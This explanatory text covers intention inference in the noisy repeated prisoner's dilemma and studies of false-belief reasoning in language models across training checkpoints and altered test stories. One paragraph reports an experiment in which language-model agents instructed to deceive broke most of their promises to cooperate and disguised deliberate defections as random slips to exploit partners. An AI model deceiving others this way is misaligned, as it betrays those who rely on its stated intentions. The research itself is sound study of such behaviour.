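Slips do more damage when the target reacts to the learner. In the usual version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. When two Tit-for-Tat players meet, a single slip makes them take turns defecting until one of them slips again. In a long game, all four combinations of moves become equally common,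 however rare slips are, and the average score falls from 3 to 2.25 points per round.

Uncertainty about intentions causes much of this kind of damage among people. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one move in eight was reversed. When players could also see their partners' intended moves, cooperation rose to the level of games without errors. More than two-thirds of these players used strategies that responded only to intended moves. Players who saw intentions also used simpler strategies, based on fewer past rounds, than players who did not. This suggests that players who cannot see intentions use the longer history to infer them.

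### An agent that infers intentions

Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an artificial agent to make this inference. The agent keeps a probability for each combination of intentions that the two players might have had, and treats their actual moves as noisy evidence. The researchers gave it the true slip rate, ε. Suppose it expects its opponent to intend cooperation with probability *p*. If it then sees a defection, the probability that the opponent meant to cooperate is

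ε*p* / [ε*p* + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*)].

With ε = 0.10 and *p* = 0.907, this comes to 0.52, so a slip is slightly more likely than hostile intent. With *p* = 0.80, it would be only 0.31. The probability is above one half exactly when 1 − *p* is less than ε, that is, when the opponent slips more often than it intends to defect.

The agent learns *p* during the game by counting, for each combination of intentions, what the opponent apparently intended in the next round. Every count starts at one, which keeps early estimates from being extreme. The agent plans three or five rounds ahead, depending on the opponent, and favours moves that should lead to high payoffs, with a bonus for moves that should teach it about the opponent's intentions or policy. At 10% noise, the full agent and Tit-for-Tat both cooperated in about 70% of rounds. Without the bonus, the figure was never above 20% at any substantial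 noise level.

The researchers compared this agent with one that used the same planning method but treated every move as intended. They tested slip rates from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and ran 30 games of 5,000 rounds in each condition. The opponents were a copy of the agent, Tit-for-Tat, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one.

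Against Tit-for-Tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better than the one that didn't until noise reached about 25%, where the two did equally well. The benefit may be small, since the chosen versions of both agents averaged 2.57 points per round at 10% noise in the shorter games that the researchers used to tune them.

Against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, inferring intentions slightly reduced the agent's score. An agent that always defects against this opponent gets 5 points in one round and 1 in the next, because the opponent switches after each bad payoff. The average is 3 points, the same as for mutual cooperation. Both agents learned to exploit this pattern whenever there was any noise, but the one that inferred intentions took longer because it expected cooperation.

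Noise hurt the agent that inferred intentions most when it played a copy of itself. The two copies both cooperated in 80% of rounds at 5% noise, 60% at 10% and 25% at 15%. Agents that took moves at face value cooperated less at 5% noise, but their cooperation declined gradually, and they did better once noise passed about 10%. In the tuning games at 20% noise, two of these agents both cooperated in 33% of rounds, compared with 13% for two agents that inferred intentions.

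The collapse came from a fall in *p*, the probability that the opponent intends to cooperate in a given round, rather than from agents losing the ability to recognise slips. Mahadew and Shock calculate that an agent looking at five rounds could excuse up to two defections at 5%, 10% or 15% noise. Even at 15%, an opponent that always meant to cooperate would stay within this limit 97% of the time. But *p* fell from 0.954 at 5% noise to 0.761 at 15%, so the probability that the opponent would intend to cooperate five times in a row, *p*⁵, fell from 0.79 to about 0.26.

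The two agents caused this themselves. After an unlucky run of slips, one agent wrongly concludes that the other is hostile, so it deliberately defects. The other correctly recognises this defection as deliberate and retaliates. Both add deliberate defections to their counts, which lowers *p* and makes the next retaliation more likely. These agents earn low rewards even though they understand each other correctly for most of the game, whereas agents in the successful misunderstandings of the signalling game earned full rewards while interpreting signals differently.

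The collapse also depends on what the agents assume at the start, although Mahadew and Shock describe it as a property of mutual inference. In their results at 15% noise, agents that began by expecting the opponent to return cooperation both cooperated in 71% of rounds. Slips alone limit this figure to (1 − ε)², or about 72%, so these agents must have intended to cooperate nearly all the time. Agents that began by expecting defection both cooperated in only 14% of rounds.

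The agent also had an unfair advantage because the researchers told it the slip rate, which the comparison agent had no way to use. An agent that had to estimate the slip rate could confuse an opponent that slips one time in ten with one that deliberately defects one time in ten. The benefit of inferring intentions also largely disappeared in the stag hunt, where a player does best by cooperating with a cooperator. Players in that game have no temptation to exploit a partner, so whether a defection was deliberate matters less.

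### Forgiving without inferring

A much simpler response to slips is to forgive some defections at random. Generous Tit-for-Tat cooperates after a cooperative move, and after a defection it cooperates with some fixed probability *g*. Mahadew and Shock object that such a rule provides no way to determine how much forgiveness the evidence supports and cannot adapt to a particular opponent. They did not test Generous Tit-for-Tat in their experiments.

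Its score against a copy of itself is easy to calculate. If *y* is the long-run share of cooperative moves, each player intends to cooperate with probability *y* + *g*(1 − *y*), so

*y* = ε + (1 − 2ε)[*y* + *g*(1 − *y*)].

With *g* = 1/3 and 15% noise, *y* is about 0.72. The two players' moves in each round are independent, so the average payoff follows directly. The table compares these calculated scores with those Mahadew and Shock measured for their agent. All scores are in points per round against a copy.

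| Noise | Always intends to cooperate (calculated) | Tit-for-Tat (calculated) | Forgives a third of defections (calculated) | Infers intentions, neutral start (measured) | Infers intentions, expects reciprocity (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.95 | 2.25 | 2.86 | 2.84 | 2.91 |
| 10% | 2.89 | 2.25 | 2.74 | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| 15% | 2.83 | 2.25 | 2.64 | 2.11 | 2.81 |

The simple rule does about as well as the neutral agent at low noise and much better at 15%, because it has no beliefs about the opponent that a run of slips could make wrong. Inference is better only when the agent starts with a suitable expectation. But the rule never learns, so against an opponent that always defects, with no slips, it averages 0.67 points per round when it could get 1 by defecting too. The defector gets 2.33, which is still less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating. Inferring intentions is therefore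 most useful to an agent that will meet many kinds of opponent, some of them hostile.

Au and Nau took a middle course by having their program wait before changing its model of an opponent. For each combination of moves in the previous round, the program learned how often the opponent cooperated next, and it looked for rules, meaning combinations that were always followed by the same move. When a move broke one of these rules, the program kept its old model for a few rounds and changed it only if the new behaviour continued. In a 2005 tournament with 10% noise, the best version came third of 165 programs, and both programs above it had help from teams of other entries that deliberately gave them points. The method depends on opponents being consistent, because an opponent that often chooses at random follows few rules without exceptions.

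Players can also tell others what they intend, which helps only if others believe them. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (2017), Arechar, Dreber and colleagues let people announce their intended moves in a noisy game. Most messages were honest, although most people lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the benefits of cooperating were high but reduced it when the benefits were low.

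Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, ran a similar test on copies of a language model, Gemma 3 12B, with 10% noise. When agents were told only to maximise their payoff, messages raised the probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. Agents told to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and the noise let them pass off deliberate defections as slips. Partners in the two-player game could respond by refusing to cooperate, but in a four-player game where everyone shared the benefits of cooperation, they could not exclude the deceiver. Messages then raised the payoff of a lone deceiver among three benevolent agents from 3.76 to 7.13 points per round and lowered the payoff of each benevolent agent from 2.14 to 1.38.

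## Belief tests across the training of language models

Pretraining, the longest stage of a language model's training, takes place long before the model interacts with people. During this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages, books and other text. Much of this text is about people who know some things and miss others. Researchers can find out when a model's answers start to reflect what a character knows by giving the same belief test to checkpoints from across pretraining.

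Researchers can run belief tests across a model's training only if its developer publishes checkpoints. Most of the evidence comes from two families of models. *Pythia* (2023) introduced models of several sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can identify exactly what text a model had been trained on by each checkpoint. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the OLMo 2 models, whose developers released the weights, the full training data, the code and thousands of checkpoints. Researchers can therefore also check whether the training data included the test.

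### One story in sixteen versions

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test that the checkpoint studies share. In each of its 12 stories, one character leaves an object somewhere and another moves it. In one story, David and Marta bring home some wine. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks, and while he is away Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back and wants the wine. The passage stops at "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to supply the next word.

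In the true belief version, David watches Marta move the wine and then goes out for snacks. He leaves and returns in both versions, so his absence alone does not reveal the answer. The ending is either explicit, using the word "thinks", or implicit, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers also varied which place the passage mentions first and which it mentions last, and mentioned each place twice. These four two-way choices make 16 versions of each story, or 192 passages in all. A model that always repeated the last place mentioned would get half of them right.

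The score for a passage compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

log₂[P(original place)/P(new place)].

Suppose that in the false belief version a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10. The score is log₂(0.30/0.10), or about 1.6. It is positive because the model gives the higher probability to "garage", which is the correct answer. If the model gives "garage" 0.05 and "fridge" 0.40 in the true belief version, the score is log₂(0.05/0.40), or −3. It is negative because the model gives the higher probability to "fridge", which is correct in this version.

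Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, so it may not show that a model responds to what David saw. For example, a model might score −1 when he misses the move and −4 when he watches it. It would choose the fridge in both cases and be 50% accurate, even though its odds on the garage would be eight times as high when he misses the move.

A model could also follow a rule about the verb, choosing the original place after "thinks" and the new place after "goes to get". It would be right on every explicit false belief passage and every implicit true belief passage, and wrong on all the others. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, but it would get a perfect score on a test that used only explicit false belief passages.

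### Grammar long before belief

In March 2026, one research team reported results on this test for 17 open models. It also tested 50 pretraining checkpoints for each of the four sizes of OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights). The team found no copy of the test stories in the training data it searched. But the stories resemble the Sally and Anne story, which is widely discussed online, so the models had probably been trained on the general pattern.

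The team compared the belief test with BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an almost identical incorrect one. OLMo 2 7B passed 80% on BLiMP within its first 25 billion tokens and stayed there. It took at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance on the belief test, and its results kept fluctuating. That is at least 12 times as much text, though elsewhere the team puts the gap at about 25 times. Reaching 80% is also a stricter standard than beating chance, so comparing when the model first beat chance on each test would probably show a wider gap.

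One possible reason for the delay is that the belief test requires the model to combine two facts, where David left the wine and whether he saw Marta move it, without writing anything down. Other reasoning of this kind also appears late. In the 8B models of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), even the simplest two-step reasoning without written steps began only after 1 trillion tokens. The similarity suggests a link, but nobody has shown that the same change in the network produces both abilities.

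### What the word "thinks" does

In the team's tests of the last pretraining checkpoints, wording strongly affected accuracy. The effect is easier to see in how often each model chose the original place, which was the correct answer if the character missed the move and incorrect if he watched it.

| OLMo 2 size | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", watched it | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", watched it |
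|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7B | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13B | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32B | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |
| Correct answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the three larger models, the word "thinks" made the original place a more common answer whether or not the character had seen the move. This raised accuracy on false belief passages and lowered it on true belief ones. The 13B model was right on 94% of explicit false belief passages, but when the character had watched the move and the passage used "thinks", it was right only 19% of the time.

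The verb does not explain all the results in the table, because some models also responded to whether the character saw the move. The 1B model chose the original place almost equally often in both cases. The 32B model chose it more often when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it, by 58 percentage points after "goes to get" and 33 points after "thinks". The 13B model's 54% in the first column looks like guessing because chance is 50%, but it is far above the 10% in the next column, which shows that the model responded strongly to what the character saw.

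To find a cause inside the network, the researchers used steering, which adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to a model's activations as it reads. They recorded the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, at the last token of each passage. They then subtracted the activations for the implicit ending from those for the explicit ending and called the result a "think" vector. They added this vector to the model's activations to make an ending more like "thinks", or subtracted it to make the ending less so. For each test story, they built the vector from the other 11 stories, so it could not contain the answer.

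The intervention worked best in layers 10 to 12. Adding the vector to implicit passages raised accuracy when the character had a false belief and lowered it when the belief was true. Subtracting it from explicit passages did the reverse. The vector thus pushed the model towards the original place, much as the word itself does, regardless of what the character had seen. Adding it to explicit false belief passages also lowered accuracy. The team attributes this drop to the vector disrupting answers that were already almost all correct.

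This is good evidence that a single direction can produce the wording effect. Calling it a "think" vector slightly overstates the result, because the two endings differ not only in the verb but also in phrasing ("is in the" versus "from the") and in whether they describe a belief or an action. Repeating the procedure with sentences such as "David says the wine is in the" would help show whether the mental verb itself matters.

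### A late rise and a simultaneous fall

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same passages to checkpoints from the Pythia and OLMo 2 families. The Pythia models had from 14 million to 12 billion weights and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The OLMo 2 models were the 1B, 7B and 13B versions, trained on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens.

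The Pythia models stayed at chance overall, whatever their size. OLMo 2 1B did too, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models improved, towards the end of pretraining. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough training text. Their statistical analysis supports this, since size helped more in models trained on more text.

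Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in the content of their training data and in how their developers built them, so comparing the two families does not isolate the effect of the amount of text. But the other team's curve for OLMo 2 7B supports the same conclusion within one family. That model settled above chance only after at least 300 billion tokens, about where Pythia's training stopped.

The most striking change came late in the pretraining of OLMo 2 13B, when its accuracy on implicit false belief passages suddenly rose above chance and its accuracy on explicit true belief passages fell below chance. This looks odd because the explicit true belief passages are easier. In them, David knows everything that the reader knows, so the model could answer correctly by giving the wine's actual location.

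A single drift towards the original place could cause both changes. In the invented example below, every score rises by 2 between an earlier and a later checkpoint.

| Passage | Earlier score | Later score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move, "goes to get" | −1 | +1 | Wrong, then right |
| Watched it, "goes to get" | −4 | −2 | Right both times |
| Missed the move, "thinks" | +2 | +4 | Right both times |
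| Watched it, "thinks" | −1 | +1 | Right, then wrong |

What David saw changes the score by 3 at both checkpoints, so this imaginary model has learned nothing more about belief. Only its bias toward the original place has grown. But its accuracy on implicit false belief passages rises from 0 to 100%, and its accuracy on explicit true belief passages falls from 100% to 0.

Drift alone cannot explain the real model's results, because the difference between passages where David watches the move and passages where he misses it must have grown from zero to the 44 points in the first table at some point during training. But a rise in false belief accuracy does not show when that happened. A better learning curve would plot the difference between the false belief and true belief scores at each checkpoint, separately for each wording.

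How suddenly the change happens is also uncertain. Rivière and colleagues chose checkpoints at roughly logarithmic intervals, close together early in training and far apart later, so a change that appears between two neighbouring checkpoints near the end may have taken hundreds of billions of tokens. When the other team tested every available checkpoint of the 7B model, results varied considerably from one to the next, so a single crossing of the chance line does not mean much by itself.

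### Changes after pretraining

Developers then train most models further to make them more useful, usually first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Rivière and colleagues found that these stages markedly improved OLMo 2 13B's accuracy on implicit false belief passages, where the verb is least likely to explain a correct answer. Accuracy on explicit passages barely changed, so the model still attributed false beliefs to characters who had watched the move.

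The 17-model study found the same partial improvement across several model families. Instruction training reduced the deficit on implicit false belief passages, but further training for reasoning made it worse and also lowered accuracy on true belief passages. The test uses the model's probabilities for the next word, whereas a reasoning model normally writes out its thoughts before answering. The results for reasoning models may therefore be a poor guide to how they would answer if they could think first.

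Further training also made the largest OLMo 2 model, the 32B version, noticeably worse on true belief passages. The team suggests that the model may have learned the general form of a false belief story so well that it gives the usual answer even when the details mean a different answer is correct.

### Facts about the scene

Before a model can work out where David will look, it presumably has to follow what happens to the wine. Rivière and colleagues tested this by adding four questions to every passage, again as sentences to complete. Two were about where the object was at the start and at the end, and two were about who put it in the first location and who moved it to the second.

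OLMo 2 13B generally learned these facts before it improved on the belief test, and it reached higher accuracy on them than on the belief test. This was clearest for the object's two locations and for who moved it. Together with the grammar results, this suggests that grammar comes first, then the basic facts of a scene, then a response to what a character knows. Each ability may help with the next, but the same order would also appear if the abilities were unrelated and the earlier questions were easier.

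The model's answers about who had originally put the object in its place did not fit the sequence. Throughout pretraining, it favoured the character who moved the object later, and rewording the questions at the last checkpoint did not help. In the story about the wine, it would tend to say that Marta had put the bottle in the garage, although it was better at predicting where David would look for it. Rivière and colleagues regard this as a sign of incoherence, since the belief test should depend on knowing who put the object where. That may be slightly too strict, because David's belief depends on where he last saw the wine, and a reader could remember that while forgetting who carried it there.

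Two models made a more serious error, about Marta's own belief. Marta moves the wine herself in every version, so she always knows where it is. The researchers replaced David's name with hers in the final sentence, which makes the new place the right answer to all 192 passages. When the sentence used "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B favoured the original place at its last pretraining checkpoint. The only other model to make this error was the tiny Pythia 14M.

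The 13B model was also more likely to choose the wrong place for Marta when David had missed the move, although what he knows does not affect what she knows. The researchers estimated that David's ignorance multiplied the odds of this error by roughly 2.5, and that the word "thinks" multiplied them by about 9.

The model that did best on David's beliefs in this study had therefore acquired an error that most of the weaker models did not make. A plausible explanation is that it had learned to recognise stories in which someone is mistaken, without reliably connecting the mistake to the right person. Sahin and colleagues describe attention heads in another model that respond to mismatches in general, including mismatches between a photograph and the present scene.

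### How much language statistics explain

Trott and colleagues designed the passages to study how people learn to reason about beliefs. Some psychologists think that children learn this partly from language, through conversation and verbs such as "know" and "think". A model trained only on text can show how much of this ability a learner might gain from language alone.

The original experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which got 74.5% of the passages right. People got 82.7% right across both true and false belief passages. That version of GPT-3 had also been trained to follow instructions. The largest version without this training scored only 60.4% on a slightly different measure, so the higher score does not come from reading text alone.

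In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 41 open models from five families. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found that 14 models responded to what the character had seen, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best result was again 74.5%, from versions of OLMo 2 13B trained beyond the checkpoint in the first table. That earlier checkpoint has an overall accuracy of 64%. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in the number of weights, although the 13B model beat the 32B one.

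The researchers then tested whether the models' probabilities could fully account for the human answers. They could not for any of the 41 models. Even after taking a model's probabilities into account, knowing whether the character had watched the move improved predictions of the human answers by a large margin. People responded more strongly to what the character had seen than any of the models did.

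The result differed for the word "thinks", which multiplied people's odds of choosing the original place by about 2.8, close to the middle of the range for the models. Trott and colleagues explain this with an idea from linguistics. A speaker who says "John thinks it is in the box" could have said "knows", so the choice of "thinks" hints that John may be wrong. A learner could pick up this hint from how people use the word. The human answers therefore fit the view that language statistics can explain the effect of "thinks" but, at least in these models, only part of the effect of what a character saw.

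The human score depends heavily on which answers count. The researchers kept 613 of the 1,156 participants in the original study, mostly because the others had not correctly reported where the object was at the start and end. If they had excluded only the answers that named neither place, human accuracy would have been 73.1%, slightly below the best models. Trott and colleagues had good reasons for the stricter rule, since many of the wrong reports named neither place, which suggests that those people were not paying attention. But they did not apply the same rule to the models. GPT-3 reported both places correctly for 86% of the stories, so the rule would have removed some of its passages too.

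The shortfall doesn't prove that language is insufficient, because another learner might still succeed and show that the ability can be learned from text. The models are still poor stand-ins for children, because they read far more text than children hear. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 30 to 110 million words, while OLMo 2 7B read at least 2,000 times as much before its scores stayed above chance.

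### A partial model of belief or a verbal habit

The results could mean that larger models gradually acquire an incomplete model of what a character believes, or that they learn to associate mental verbs with mistakes. The second reading explains most of the failures, including the poor results on explicit true belief passages and the wrong answers about Marta. The steering experiment also supports it.

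The endings of the implicit passages contain no mental verbs. On these passages, the 32B model chose the original place in 83% of cases when the character missed the move and 25% when he watched it. A habit tied to mental verbs cannot explain this difference, so the model must be using something about the event itself.

A simpler test supports the same conclusion. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short scenes in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model then completes a sentence about what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Sometimes Carol sees the first painter, which gives her a false belief, and sometimes the second, which gives her a true one. A model that treated "thinks" as "is wrong about" would fail half of the scenes. Three models with about 7 billion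 weights solved the scenes whichever painter Carol saw. Three models with about 3 billion weights did not, including one that scored 87% but did much better when Carol saw the second painter.

These scenes state whom Carol sees, so they require less inference than a story in which David is out buying snacks. Models might therefore learn to respond to phrases about seeing before they can work out what somebody must have missed. The 192 passages do not completely rule out a similar shortcut, because they come from only 12 stories and usually signal David's knowledge with similar phrases, such as "watches" or "while David is gone".

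Trott and colleagues recommend one of the solutions that animal researchers use for the same problem, which is to vary why someone fails to see an event. The person might have closed eyes, be behind a barrier or have turned away. A learner that infers in each case that the person doesn't know about the event has learned something more general than a response to one phrase. Tests that alter familiar stories so that such shortcuts fail apply the same idea to fully trained models.

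On present evidence, the larger OLMo 2 models have a partial model of belief. They respond to what a character saw, even without a mental verb to prompt them. But the wording of the question can override that response, and the failure on Marta suggests that the models don't reliably tie it to a particular character. A model of another agent should carry over to new situations, and a question about the other character in the same story should be an easy case.

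How far these findings apply to other language models is uncertain. Researchers chose these models because their checkpoints are public, and they are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The checkpoint studies also followed only one training run for each size of OLMo 2, so abilities could appear in a different order in another run. Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested seven larger open models, most with about 70 billion weights. All of them responded to what the character had seen, but their accuracy still ranged from only 57.8% to 73.4%. Steele and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 made no errors in the simpler test with the painted cup, but neither company has published the checkpoints that would show when in training those models learned to do it.

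## Altered belief tests on trained language models

When a company keeps its checkpoints private, researchers can still study how the finished model solves a belief test by altering the story. Some changes should reverse the right answer. If Sally watches through a window while Anne moves the marble, she will look in the box, not the basket. Other changes, such as adding a remark about the weather, should make no difference. A model that works out what Sally knows will change its answer only in the first case, while one that only recognises the familiar plot will answer "basket" every time. Liu and Ding used similar logic when they altered Centaur's instructions.

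### From memory networks to GPT-4

*How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) tested memory networks, which store the sentences of a story and learn which ones to consult for each question. In one condition, the training stories stated Sally's belief, as in "Sally believes the milk is in the pantry", followed by a question about where she searched. The trained network passed the false belief test but failed the true belief one. It had apparently learned to find the sentence that mentions both Sally and a container. In both tests, that sentence says that Sally put the milk in the pantry, which gives the wrong answer in the true belief test, where she then sees Anne move it to the fridge. Even when the training stories included both tests, median accuracy was only about 55%. Giving the network a separate memory for each character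 improved its results.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 90% of his false belief tasks. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* recounts that GPT-3.5 had solved 35% and two earlier models 10%, and that Kosinski suggested theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. Tomer Ullman disagreed. His paper *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) showed that small changes to the stories in such tasks made GPT-3.5 fail.

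Kosinski's later version used stricter tests. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. The tasks included controls in which the character knows the truth or finds the container open.

### Why a transparent container is hard

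In one of Kosinski's stories, a container in the freezer holds ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model must identify which of the two foods she loves eating. The answer is jam, because Anna believes that is what the container holds.

Ullman's alteration makes the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so her delight means that she loves ice cream. In Ullman's test, GPT-3.5 still gave the label a probability of 95%. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. If GPT-4 had ignored the word "transparent" and followed the label as often as it did in the original stories, it would have been right about 10% of the time.

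To find out where the models went wrong, Pi and colleagues wrote the missing inferences into the story one at a time. They used 14 scenarios and asked each model about every version 20 times.

| Altered story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
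| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

The sentences about recognising the label and recognising the contents are almost identical, so comparing them rules out the story's extra length as the explanation for GPT-4's improvement. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it.

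Keller and Eisenmann interpret this as a gap in the models' knowledge of the world, since a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. The table doesn't support this well, because telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the container did not help. GPT-4 failed to infer what Anna knew from what she could see, and this inference is a central part of modelling her mind. When the last version stated what she knew, GPT-4 usually disregarded the label. It could therefore use a stated mental state, which a learner that only followed the familiar plot could not do.

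### Ten kinds of alteration

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, turned Ullman's examples into a systematic test. They wrote seven basic scenarios and altered them in up to ten ways, five of which came from Ullman, to produce 1,088 questions. They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, with 33 to 132 billion weights. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table gives their average accuracy on the false belief questions.

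| Alteration | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Unrelated details added | 67% | 79% |
| Question asks about another character | 72% | 77% |
| A known trickster gives misleading information | 36% | 61% |
| Character infers the answer from a past pattern | 51% | 52% |
| Character filled or labelled the container | 46% | 50% |
| Container is transparent | 39% | 44% |
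| Object changes by itself | 56% | 44% |
| Character infers the contents from people's feelings | 38% | 26% |
| Character cannot understand the label | 35% | 27% |
| Object is "on" something instead of "in" it | 33% | 24% |

Adding unrelated details to the text had almost no effect on direct answers, but the models did much worse when the alteration changed what the character knew. No model got more than half of the questions right for all ten alterations, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

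To score the reasoning, Nickel and colleagues listed the beliefs that a character could reasonably hold after each sentence. In one story, Esther finds a gift box and shakes it, but cannot tell whether it contains chocolate truffles or liquorice. A card from her parents says they are sure she will like the present, but her belief is still "unknown". It becomes "truffles" when the story adds that she had told her parents she likes truffles and no other sweets. The box actually contains liquorice. The models had to state Esther's belief after every sentence. A chain of reasoning could omit repeated beliefs, and it counted as correct if it followed a permitted sequence and ended with the right belief.

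Step-by-step reasoning helped most with the trickster and the unaltered stories, but it lowered average accuracy for four alterations. It also worsened many answers to questions about the true state of the world. Nickel and colleagues suggest that early details, such as a character's inability to read, lose influence as the intermediate steps accumulate. This is plausible, but they did not test it by moving those details to the end of the story.

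Many of the differences in the table are uncertain because, judging from the percentages, each model answered only about 8 to 14 questions per alteration. A single answer could change a model's score by 7 to 12 percentage points. The improvement with the trickster is more convincing because all six models improved. When the object changed by itself, four models did worse with step-by-step reasoning and the other two stayed the same.

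Models that reasoned correctly were more likely to answer correctly, with a correlation between 0.31 and 0.58. Nickel and colleagues infer that the models mostly relied on their written reasoning. However, reasoning had to end with the right belief to count as correct, so some correlation was almost guaranteed. A more informative test would be to change one step in the reasoning and see whether the model's answer changes.

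### Models trained to reason

Nickel and colleagues left out models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, because such models do not reliably write their reasoning in a prescribed format. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) studied these models, testing GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Anthropic's Claude, with Claude's reasoning switched on and off. The researchers wrote 14 new questions based on seven of Ullman's alterations to reduce the chance that the questions were in the models' training data.

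Reasoning helped Claude with four of the seven alterations, raising its total score on them from 5 to 8 out of 8, counting half marks for partly correct answers. On a fifth, it got full marks with or without reasoning. The other two were harder. Only GPT-5 got any marks on the transparent container questions, and it got half. No model got any marks when an object was on top of something instead of inside it.

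In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest. While he is at school, Lin moves it onto a suitcase in the same room, so Adu should be able to see it when he returns. According to its reasoning summary, Claude identified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues argue that training in reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them fundamentally new forms of social reasoning. They cite earlier research in which such training did not let models solve problems beyond the reach of the original model. They also describe a story in which Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed his own label, but corrected itself when asked why. This suggests that Claude could already find the right answer,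 although the question may also have hinted that its first answer was wrong.

The experiment can't settle the matter because Claude with reasoning switched off differs from Claude before it was trained to reason. De Haan and colleagues propose giving an original model and its reasoning-trained version many attempts at each question. Their view would gain support if the original model found each answer that the trained one found at least once in its own attempts.

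They also suggest that the two hardest alterations require the reader to picture the scene. Pi and colleagues found evidence against this for GPT-4, which did no better when the story explained that anyone could see inside the container. The newer models may fail for a different reason.

True belief controls are another reason to be cautious about reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues report earlier results from a reworded version of the Sally and Anne test. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models that can be set to think for longer.

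| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning made o3-mini almost perfect on false beliefs, but the model lost exactly as much accuracy on true beliefs. It had become more likely to treat a character as mistaken, and the word "thinks" had a similar effect on the OLMo 2 models. With o1, more reasoning improved accuracy on true beliefs with little loss of accuracy on false beliefs, so the trade-off is not inevitable. A test of false beliefs alone would have shown a large improvement for o3-mini and none for o1.

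### Testing for a causal model of the mind

A learner can pass both the false belief test and its control with a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them". *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls this kind of ability associative theory of mind, because it links cues directly to behaviour. A causal theory of mind includes understanding how beliefs and desires produce behaviour.

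Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o has a causal theory of mind. They argue that such a theory should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically; abstract, working across situations that look different; and consistent, with predictions of actions that fit its explanations of them. These criteria do not require the model to think like a person.

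The simple task, ContainerWorld, tests coherence. Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the contents, Jason's beliefs about them and which fruit he likes, and the model predicts which container he will open. Nine possible pairs of contents, nine pairs of beliefs and three sets of tastes make 243 prompts.

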